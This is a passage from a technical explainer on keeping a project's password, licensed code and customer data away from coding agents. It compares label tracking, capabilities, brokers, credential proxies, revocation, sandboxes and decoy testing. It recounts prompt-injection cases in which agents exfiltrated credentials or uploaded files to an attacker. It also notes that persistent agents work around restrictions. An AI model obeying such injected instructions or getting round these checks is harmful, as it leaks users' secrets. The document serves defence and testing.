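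Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot's command-line version, which keeps one label for the whole context. So far it enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's MCP server and for none on other servers. GitHub's server labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. This prevents a public bug report from making the agent publish private code, and the agent can still work without interruption if the repositories are all public or all private. But a web page saved in a private repository would count as trusted.

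Labels can also catch a mistake when there is no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

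All these systems depend on the tool to label its result correctly. A shell tool usually can't, which is why labels on tool calls missed nearly all the violations hidden in scripts and other files in the ActPlane tests. Kim and colleagues' Flowsh labels each command, and FIDES could use that label instead to decide whether the main model may see the output. For instance, if the error message from a failed build quotes `vendor/tariff/`, FIDES could keep the message in a variable, and a quarantined model on the company's own machines could report only the type of error and the line number.

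## Can capabilities let an agent use a file without being able to read or leak it?

A coding agent usually starts with all of its user's access, and each deny rule removes access to certain paths. In a capability system, a program starts with no access and can use only the objects for which it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it.

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) described capabilities for shared computers. Each computation has a list of capabilities, called a C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. Programs refer to a segment by the number of its entry, so they cannot refer to a segment that has no entry in the list.

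The permission code X lets a computation run the code in a segment but not read it as data. If the firm that licenses `vendor/tariff/` supplied machine code, the billing company could in principle run it with only X permission. But the firm supplies source code, which a compiler has to read as data.

An agent in a capability system starts with no access, so it can't open a file the owner forgot about, such as last year's `old/export.csv`. But the owner has to grant access to everything the work needs. Most owners would grant whole directories rather than thousands of separate files, which would also give the agent access to any secrets in those directories.

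### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

Users of a compiler could choose a file to receive its debugging output, and one user chose BILL, the file that held the billing records. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

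It was hard to say what the compiler should have checked. Refusing names in other directories would have blocked legitimate requests, and refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whose permission to use for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. By then, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

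Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify which authority to use. A program like this is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to do something for a requester that the requester isn't allowed to do.

In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one. Lecture notes from the University of Washington compare this with checking every file name against the user's permissions, which is open to races between the check and the use. A capability avoids these races because it refers to the file itself.

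The billing project's compiler is a deputy too. If the agent asks it to print a file from `vendor/tariff/`, the compiler opens the file with permission that the owner meant only for the build. In a capability system, the owner's build recipe would hold the references to the licensed code, and the agent couldn't point the compiler at a file unless the agent had a reference to that file.

The licensed text can still leak. The agent's code uses the licensed module, so the compiler has to combine the two. If the agent can choose an output mode that prints the combined text, the licensed lines end up in a file the agent is allowed to read. Unlike the Tymshare compiler, which wrote to the wrong file, this one reads and writes the right files but copies licensed text between them.

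### Capabilities on an ordinary operating system

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to Unix without replacing its existing interfaces. It builds on the file descriptor, which already resembles a capability because a program can't use an open file without one and can't forge one. But the descriptor's limits were crude, and a program could use even a read-only descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum gives each descriptor a detailed list of rights, such as reading, writing or moving to another position in the file, and the kernel enforces them whenever a program uses the descriptor.

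A process then enters capability mode, which it can't leave. In this mode it can use only the descriptors it holds and the files beneath any directory it holds a descriptor for. It can't use global names such as absolute file paths or network addresses. Already open descriptors are the normal way to grant access in Capsicum, though they are a possible gap in a Landlock sandbox.

A compression program, for instance, can open its input and output, restrict the input to reading and the output to writing, and enter capability mode before it processes any data. If an attacker takes over the program through a malicious input, they can corrupt the output but can't open the user's private key.

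Some programs don't know which files they need until they are running. A trusted helper outside the sandbox can open such a file and send the program a restricted file descriptor over a local socket. A harness could do this for an agent's commands. But the helper has all the user's access and takes requests from the agent, so it could become a confused deputy itself. It must check each request against a policy, and if that policy is a deny list, the agent can again get files the list omits.

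According to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory, Capsicum shipped as an experimental feature in FreeBSD 9.0, and its developers adapted programs including gzip, the network tool tcpdump and the Chromium browser. Adapting a program takes work because any function that expects a file name has to accept an open file instead. Coding agents run compilers, package managers and test tools that routinely open files by name, so few would work in capability mode without changes.

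### The argument about confinement

Even if a program starts with the right capabilities, it might pass one to a program that shouldn't have it. In 1984, Boebert argued that a pure capability system couldn't prevent this, and many researchers took his argument as proof that such systems couldn't confine information. Miller, Yee and Shapiro set out his argument and replied to it in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003).

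Boebert imagined two programs, Alice with low clearance and Bob with high clearance, and a memory segment at each level. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the two programs have these permissions:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read, write | Write |
| Bob | Read | Read, write |

Alice stores her capability to write to the low segment in that segment. Bob is allowed to read the segment, so he can get the capability from it. He can then read secrets from the high segment and write them to the low one, where Alice can read them. Each step is allowed, but the result breaks the rule against writing to a lower security level.

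The argument works only if a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. This is true if a capability is just a string of bits, like a password. Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems have separate permissions for reading data and reading capabilities. Such a system can let Bob read data but not capabilities from the low segment, so Alice's trick fails.

Capabilities can also confine a whole group of programs. For Alice to give Bob a capability, she must already hold one that lets her send to Bob. A transfer therefore can't connect two programs that had no path between them. If no capability held in the group leads outside it, the programs in the group can't pass any capability out.

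Working systems support the reply. Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems were fundamentally unable to solve the confinement problem, but eight pages later he wrote that one of them, KeyKOS, had solved it. EROS, a later system, tests whether a new program's capabilities would let it send information out. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory describes *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000) as a proof that the test is correct.

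Boebert was right about the design he described, but his conclusion doesn't apply to capability systems in general. The replies hold only if every channel on which a confined program can send leads to a recipient who is allowed to have the data. Leaks through timing or memory use need separate limits.

A compiler that can read `vendor/tariff/` and write to a file the agent can read doesn't meet this condition. Removing every channel between the compiler and the agent would protect the code, but the agent couldn't tell whether the build worked.

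The owner can put another program between the agent and the files to limit what the agent gets back. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the supposed proofs against capability systems considered only which programs held which references. A program that holds a reference can also restrict what others do through it. For example, a program might hold the licensed files and offer the agent a single operation, "build my code". The agent could then use the files without reading them, as long as the replies didn't contain their text.

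### A broker that runs the build

Roy describes a program like this, a broker, that an ordinary user can set up without changing the kernel. The protected files belong to a second user account, outside the part of the filesystem the agent can see. The agent sends the broker only the name of a revision of its own code. The broker builds that revision with a recipe the agent can't edit, filters the output and sends back a reply.

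The agent can start the compiler but can't choose its options, so it can't use them to print the licensed files. If the owner also moves those files' version-control history to the second account, the agent can't read them through the history either. It could still read any copy left in its own repository.

Roy identifies two drawbacks. First, the compiler's output contains text from the protected files, so the protection depends on the filter. Second, strict filtering breaks the cycle in which the agent edits the code, builds it and fixes the errors. A reply of only "pass" or "fail" gives the agent little information for fixing errors, but the full error message may include the line the broker was meant to protect.

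A compromise is to return only the type of error and the line number. With 500 error types and 2,000 line numbers, there are a million possible replies, so each carries at most about 20 bits. A quoted line of 80 characters can carry up to 640 bits. At 20 bits per build, copying 100 kilobytes of arbitrary data would take at least 40,000 builds. Source code is partly predictable, so an attacker would need fewer builds to copy it, but a daily limit on builds would still make the copying very slow.

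This calculation covers only the reply. If the broker also returns the compiled program, the agent can examine the constants and routine names inside it. The broker could keep the program and return only test results, but the tests must not run under the account that owns the licensed files, because the agent wrote the code being tested and that code could open the files and print them. The same applies to any build script the agent can edit.

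A person also has to own the recipe and review each library the agent adds and each change it makes to the build, so people keep some of the work the agent was supposed to take over. Roy recommends a broker where the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. `vendor/tariff/` fits that description well, but a broker wouldn't suit a team that wanted the agent to improve the protected code itself.

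### A proxy that adds the password

An agent can more easily use a password without reading it, because a program usually needs the password only to log in, and the program's results rarely depend on the exact characters. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) puts the login step outside the agent's sandbox. Programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder instead of the real password or access key. When they put the placeholder in a web request, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value.

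The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only if the request goes to the right domain, uses a permitted method (such as reading or posting) and has a path that starts with a permitted prefix. An agent that followed an injected instruction to send the key to an attacker's server would therefore send only the placeholder.

The agent can still use the key for anything the proxy permits. If the key allows posting comments on a public project, the agent can post customer data there without seeing the key. Aegis OS inspects the contents of requests to catch some of these leaks, but inspection can miss data that the agent encoded or reworded. The agent can also receive the key in a reply if the service has a diagnostic page that repeats the request it received, so the proxy should check replies for the key as well.

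Zhao tested 80 attacks in eight categories, including attempts to use a permitted site for a forbidden purpose. All 80 succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with Aegis OS on either macOS or Linux. When Zhao switched off one component at a time, the attacks that component was meant to stop succeeded again. This is useful evidence that each component works, but the same person designed the attacks and the defences. The protection also works only if the agent's file operations and commands go through Aegis OS. A built-in shell tool left active outside it could still read the original `.env`.

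The billing project's tests log in to a database, and most databases don't use web requests, so the owner would need a similar proxy for the database's own protocol. The tests would connect to the proxy without a password, and the proxy would log in for them. The agent could then run any query the account allows, so the account should be able to reach only test data. It also shouldn't be able to create accounts, because the agent could then create a login of its own.

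### Taking a capability back

An agent that needs a file for ten minutes may keep access to it for the rest of the session. Capability systems had a solution by 1974. As Miller and colleagues describe it, Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder instead of her own reference to Carol. The forwarder passes Bob's messages on to Carol, and Alice can switch it off. Once she does, Bob's reference stops working, and so does any copy he has given to others.

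*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same principle to coding agents in a system called PORTICO. The owner writes a contract that lists the files the agent has from the start, the files it may request and the events that end each grant. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program starts with one source file and its test, and may request a second source file. PORTICO grants the request by creating a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that grant. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's tools and refuses any later attempt to use it.

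Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a person's approval, can end or renew a grant, so the agent can't extend its access by claiming that it is still working.

The clearest test compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never revoked them. Agents completed the task in all ten runs with each version. After the grant should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to read the file again, and the other version allowed all ten. In another six cases, a model was told to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the Git repository or contact a network address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the version without revocation allowed them all.

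These results show that revocation works as designed, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions. In the broader tests, the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so PORTICO's record of zero violations depends on the contract being right.

PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs across 37 programming tasks, each run five times, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. Without the option to request more files, PORTICO's completion rate fell to 21%. In further tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some agents didn't ask for a new one.

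Revoking a capability doesn't erase what the agent has already read, which stays in its context. Revocation can prevent later changes to `customers.csv`, but it can't keep `vendor/tariff/` secret after a single read. Of the systems he compared, Roy considers PORTICO's rules the closest match to what he needs, but they cover only one reader, and his compiler has to keep opening files that the agent must never see. PORTICO's guarantees also don't cover shell commands that bypass it.

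Permission can also end while an action is under way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes tests in which the owner withdrew or changed an approval during a task. Giving a GPT model a tool to check the approval's status reduced its unauthorised changes from 25 to 2 in 36 runs, but this protection depends on the model using the tool. Having the system check the approval immediately before the write avoids that dependence.

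### Capabilities taken from the user's request

PORTICO's owner has to write a contract in advance, whereas *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the agent's permissions from the user's request. Each permission has limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. PACE reads only the trusted channel that carries the request, so a hostile web page can't add a permission or widen one.

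Before each tool call, PACE runs a capability check that compares the call's effects with these permissions. It also runs a path check, which uses a record of where the data came from to determine whether untrusted or protected data could reach a harmful action. If so, PACE looks for a step to block. In addition, PACE searches for known secrets in several encodings, but it can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. The search therefore works better for passwords than for source code or a summary of customer records.

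The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. A separate search for attacks designed to get past PACE succeeded on none of 30 targets, compared with 21 without a defence. With only 30 targets, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 11%.

To find out which parts mattered, they switched the checks on and off in 1,167 cases. The results for the AgentDojo cases were:

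| Checks in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check | 0% | 13.6% |
| Capability check | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it flagged something to block in 5,842 of 6,647 calls, much like the over-tainting that occurs when a label covers the whole context. The full system recovers some of the lost tasks by allowing calls that the capability check approves, even when the path check would block them.

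This matters for secrecy because PACE's proof that protected data can't reach a harmful action holds only if nothing overrides the path check's decision. Li and colleagues describe a certified version that always follows that decision, but the version they tested doesn't always follow it. The good completion rates therefore come from a version without the full guarantee. Across the full benchmarks, PACE lowered completion by at most three percentage points, but in the AgentDyn cases used to compare checks, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

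PACE's capabilities also differ from those of Dennis and Van Horn. The agent still names the file or recipient it wants, and PACE looks up whether the request permits it. The programs inside a tool keep the access they already had, and PACE's guarantees don't cover effects that a tool doesn't declare. A build is one tool call that may start hundreds of programs, so the owner of the billing project would still need the broker to keep the compiler from printing `vendor/tariff/`.

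## How would each mechanism protect the same repository?

The owner of the billing project can choose from five arrangements: a deny list in the harness, a path rule in the kernel, an environment without the protected files, a broker or proxy that uses the files for the agent, and label tracking. In the table below, data is "unseen" if it never reaches the model, "kept in" if it never reaches an outsider, and "unaltered" if untrusted data can't change it. The owner wants the password and licensed code to be unseen and kept in, and the customer table to be kept in and unaltered.

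A goal counts as met only if it holds even when an attacker chooses the agent's tool calls. The comparison treats each arrangement separately, assuming a hosted model and no other network limits. Unlike Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the kernel rule covers the harness and its helpers as well as shell commands. The label tracker checks both what enters the context and what leaves the machine.

| Arrangement | Password in `.env` | Licensed code | Customer table | What the owner has to trust |
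|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny list in the harness | Tests run; no goal met | Build runs; no goal met | Analysis runs if the list blocks only edits; no goal met | The agent and every program it can start |
| Kernel path rule without exceptions | Tests can't log in; unseen and kept in | Build fails; unseen and kept in, apart from copies elsewhere | Analysis runs if the rule blocks only writing; unaltered | The kernel and the owner's list of paths |
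| Files left out | Tests can't log in; unseen and kept in | Build fails without a substitute; unseen and kept in | Analysis can't start; kept in and unaltered | The container or virtual machine, and whoever chose its contents |
| Broker or proxy | Tests run; unseen and kept in | Build runs with shortened errors; unseen and kept in, apart from what the replies reveal | Analysis runs; unaltered | The broker's code, build recipe and filter |
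| Label tracking | Tests run, but someone must release the results; unseen and kept in | Build runs, but someone must release the errors; unseen and kept in | Analysis runs with some approvals; kept in and unaltered | The first labels, the monitor, the harness and the person who approves |

### Where the table is open to argument

The first row's harsh assessment is reasonable even though models now resist most prompt injections. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker can also reach the agent through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the user's cloud credentials, encode them and send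 them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detect actions the user didn't ask for, and here the instruction came from the user.

The same exercise matters for the last row, because a label tracker treats the user's prompt as trusted. Under robust declassification, a similar prompt could therefore make the agent send out the customer table. The last row assumes a stricter policy, in which every recipient must be allowed to read the data. Kim and colleagues note that this policy may require more approvals.

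To let the tests run, the kernel rule could allow only the test runner to read `.env`, but a test written by the agent could then print the password. The password is safer if no process in the agent's environment ever holds it, and only the proxy does this while still letting the tests run.

Claude Code has a placeholder proxy for shell commands, similar to the one in Aegis OS. It can't log in to the billing project's database because, as Anthropic notes, most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and can't connect from the sandbox even to an approved host. By default, Claude Code also leaves a file unprotected if the owner's pattern for finding the secret in it matches nothing, so commands can read the real contents.

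Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower proxy for Git, which checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the real access token. A database proxy could similarly check the account and database name before logging in.

The owner could leave out the licensed source without stopping the build by compiling `vendor/tariff/` once on another machine and giving the agent only the compiled library. The agent would still get full error messages about its own code, and the owner wouldn't need a broker. But the library would still contain the numerical constants from the source. In a tariff module, those may be the rates themselves, which could be what the licensor most wants to protect. A broker that doesn't give the agent the compiled program is safer.

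Roy considered an ActPlane rule that would let the compiler, but not the agent, read the data. The compiler inherits the agent's label when the agent starts it, so the rule blocks the compiler too and the build fails. An exception for the compiler fixes the build but again lets the agent read the data through the compiler's printing modes. Flowsh labels the data instead of blocking the compiler, so the build can run without an exception.

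A broker can provide customer rows through a read-only query service, which protects the table from changes. Once the rows are in the agent's context, the broker cannot control where they go next.

### A layered arrangement

No single option meets all of the owner's needs. But the owner can start by separating the coding work from the analysis, because the coding doesn't need the customer table and the analysis doesn't need the password or the licensed code.

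For coding, the owner runs the whole harness, including its hooks and MCP servers, in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says a sandbox around shell commands isn't enough by itself for fully unattended runs. The environment holds the agent's own code but not the protected files or any old revisions that contain them. A build broker and a database proxy run outside it under another account. The agent can connect only to the broker, the proxy, the model provider and the package repositories.

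The analysis uses two sessions. The first can browse the web but has no customer data, and it saves competitors' prices to a file. The second receives that file and a read-only view of the customer table, and it can contact only the model provider. A hidden instruction among the prices may still distort the analysis, but it can't change the table or send rows to a stranger's server. A label tracker marks all of the second session's output as customer data.

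Each layer stops a failure that the others would let through:

| Layer | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine around the harness | An MCP server reads a private key from the user's home directory into the context |
| Build broker | The compiler prints the licensed code |
| Database proxy | A test prints the password |
| Read-only customer table | The agent overwrites the table by mistake, with no untrusted data involved |
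| Network limits | The agent sends a forgotten export, wrongly labelled public, to a stranger's server |
| Label tracking | A later session with wider network access uploads the results of the analysis |
| Deny list | The built-in read tool opens a new `.env` that a setup script created during the session |

Here the deny list protects only against accidents, but it takes almost no effort to add. The label on the results is useful only if the owner copies them out in a way that keeps their extended attributes.

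The network limits can still let data out through the model provider's own address. In a case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload other files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the connection because the product can't work without that address. Anthropic then added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The billing project needs the same check, because an address doesn't show whose account is receiving the data.

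Anthropic also found that the established isolation tools in its products were dependable, but its own custom proxy failed. In the billing project, the broker and the database proxy are the custom parts, so they need the most testing.

### Testing with decoys

Before relying on the arrangement, the owner can test it on a copy of the project in which every secret is a decoy. Each decoy contains a different random marker, so a marker that turns up elsewhere shows which file leaked. The owner should also put a unique marker in an old revision, a forgotten export and the home directory. In `vendor/tariff/`, markers should go in a constant as well as a comment, because compiling removes comments. Nobody should type a marker into a request, because it would then appear in the transcript even if no file had leaked.

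The first tests don't need a model. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) ran three kinds of probe before each agent session. Direct probes attempt a forbidden operation, adversarial probes try to get around the restriction (for instance, through a child process), and enablement probes confirm that permitted work still succeeds. If a required probe failed, the agent didn't start and the researchers set up a new environment. The billing project's owner could write a similar script that tries each class of route: another program, another path, a search, the output of a permitted program, a derived file and a helper outside the sandbox.

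The probes must run where the agent's commands run. Commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. In a similar exercise at UT Austin, students ask Codex to write a file outside the permitted directories, refuse the permission prompt and check that no file appeared.

Next, the owner gives the agent both ordinary tasks and tasks with planted injections, then searches for the markers. The search should cover session transcripts, requests to the model provider, build products, logs, search indexes and all other outgoing traffic. Reading encrypted traffic requires a proxy that can decrypt it. At least one run should have the protections turned off. If the search finds no markers in that run, finding none in the other runs is not evidence that the protections work.

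Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* to test agents that run continuously on a user's computer. They planted marked credentials, ran 406 attack tasks and searched nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, saved memory and logs. Between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and platform. Malicious plugins, which run inside the harness, succeeded every time on platforms without special protection, whichever model was used. The researchers could find these failures because they tested real harnesses rather than a simplified copy, so the owner should also test with the project's actual hooks and MCP servers installed.

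An exact search misses altered copies. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark with a marker that helps detect copying, describes a search in two stages. The first ignores differences in case and spacing, and the second also accepts strings that differ from the marker by a few characters. This would find a shortened marker but not an encoded or compressed one, and Git compresses the revisions it stores. The owner can decode common formats before searching, but a paraphrase won't match any marker, so someone has to read a sample of what the agent wrote to check for the licensed code and the customer table. An invented customer with a strange reason for leaving would make a paraphrase easier to spot.

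Decoys can stay in the project afterwards as an alarm. If *m* real credentials and *k* decoys are visible and an attacker picks one at random, the chance of picking a decoy is *k*/(*m* + *k*). With four decoys and one real password, that is 80%. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) warns that attackers may recognise decoys by their prefix, length or checksum. The chance also falls if an attacker can see which password the tests use.

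### How much does a clean result prove?

Testing a fixed rule takes fewer trials than testing a model, because if the kernel refuses a read once, it will refuse the same read again. One test per route is enough until the software or the configuration changes. The owner has to repeat the tests of an agent because it may behave differently each time.

Suppose 40 independent trials produce no leak. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

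(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The result is therefore still consistent with leaks in about 7% of sessions. The owner would need 299 trials without a leak to bring the upper limit on the leak rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. If the owner runs 42 trials, seven for each of the six classes of route, the upper limit for any one class is about 35%.

Even these limits are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Forty runs of one injection are weak evidence about another, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. Trials are therefore good for finding routes that the script missed, but they can't replace boundaries that hold whatever the model does.

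### What restrictions cost the agent

In an August 2026 study, Davidovich and colleagues also measured how much restrictions reduce an agent's success. They ran 12 models, each in its own harness or a shared one, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. At the control level, the agent has administrator rights, a writable filesystem and an open network. The middle level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level, which draws on security controls from the US standards agency NIST, also makes most of the filesystem read-only, limits the network to a list of 205 domains and blocks ways of regaining privileges.

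Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level, most of them because they require writing to a protected directory. The results for the other 82 were:

| Outcome | Control | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. Across all 89 tasks, the loss in success rate at the strictest level ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Costs rose for every model, with an increase of 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna and the largest increase, 167%, for Grok 4.5.

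The agents rarely gave up. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from working around the restrictions, for example by building tools from source. These workarounds were legitimate in those tasks, but an equally persistent agent might look for another copy of a protected file.

An owner can predict much of the drop in an agent's success rate before the agent starts. Success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked at the strictest level, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. The billing project's owner should therefore run the usual build and tests by hand in the new environment and fix whatever fails.

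The study measures how much restrictions hinder the agent, but doesn't test whether they keep data secret. The strictest level blocks most writing but allows reading, so the agent could still read a password in `.env`. The 205 domains it allows include services where anyone can store files, such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud. That list may suit programming, but the session that analyses the customer table needs a much shorter one.
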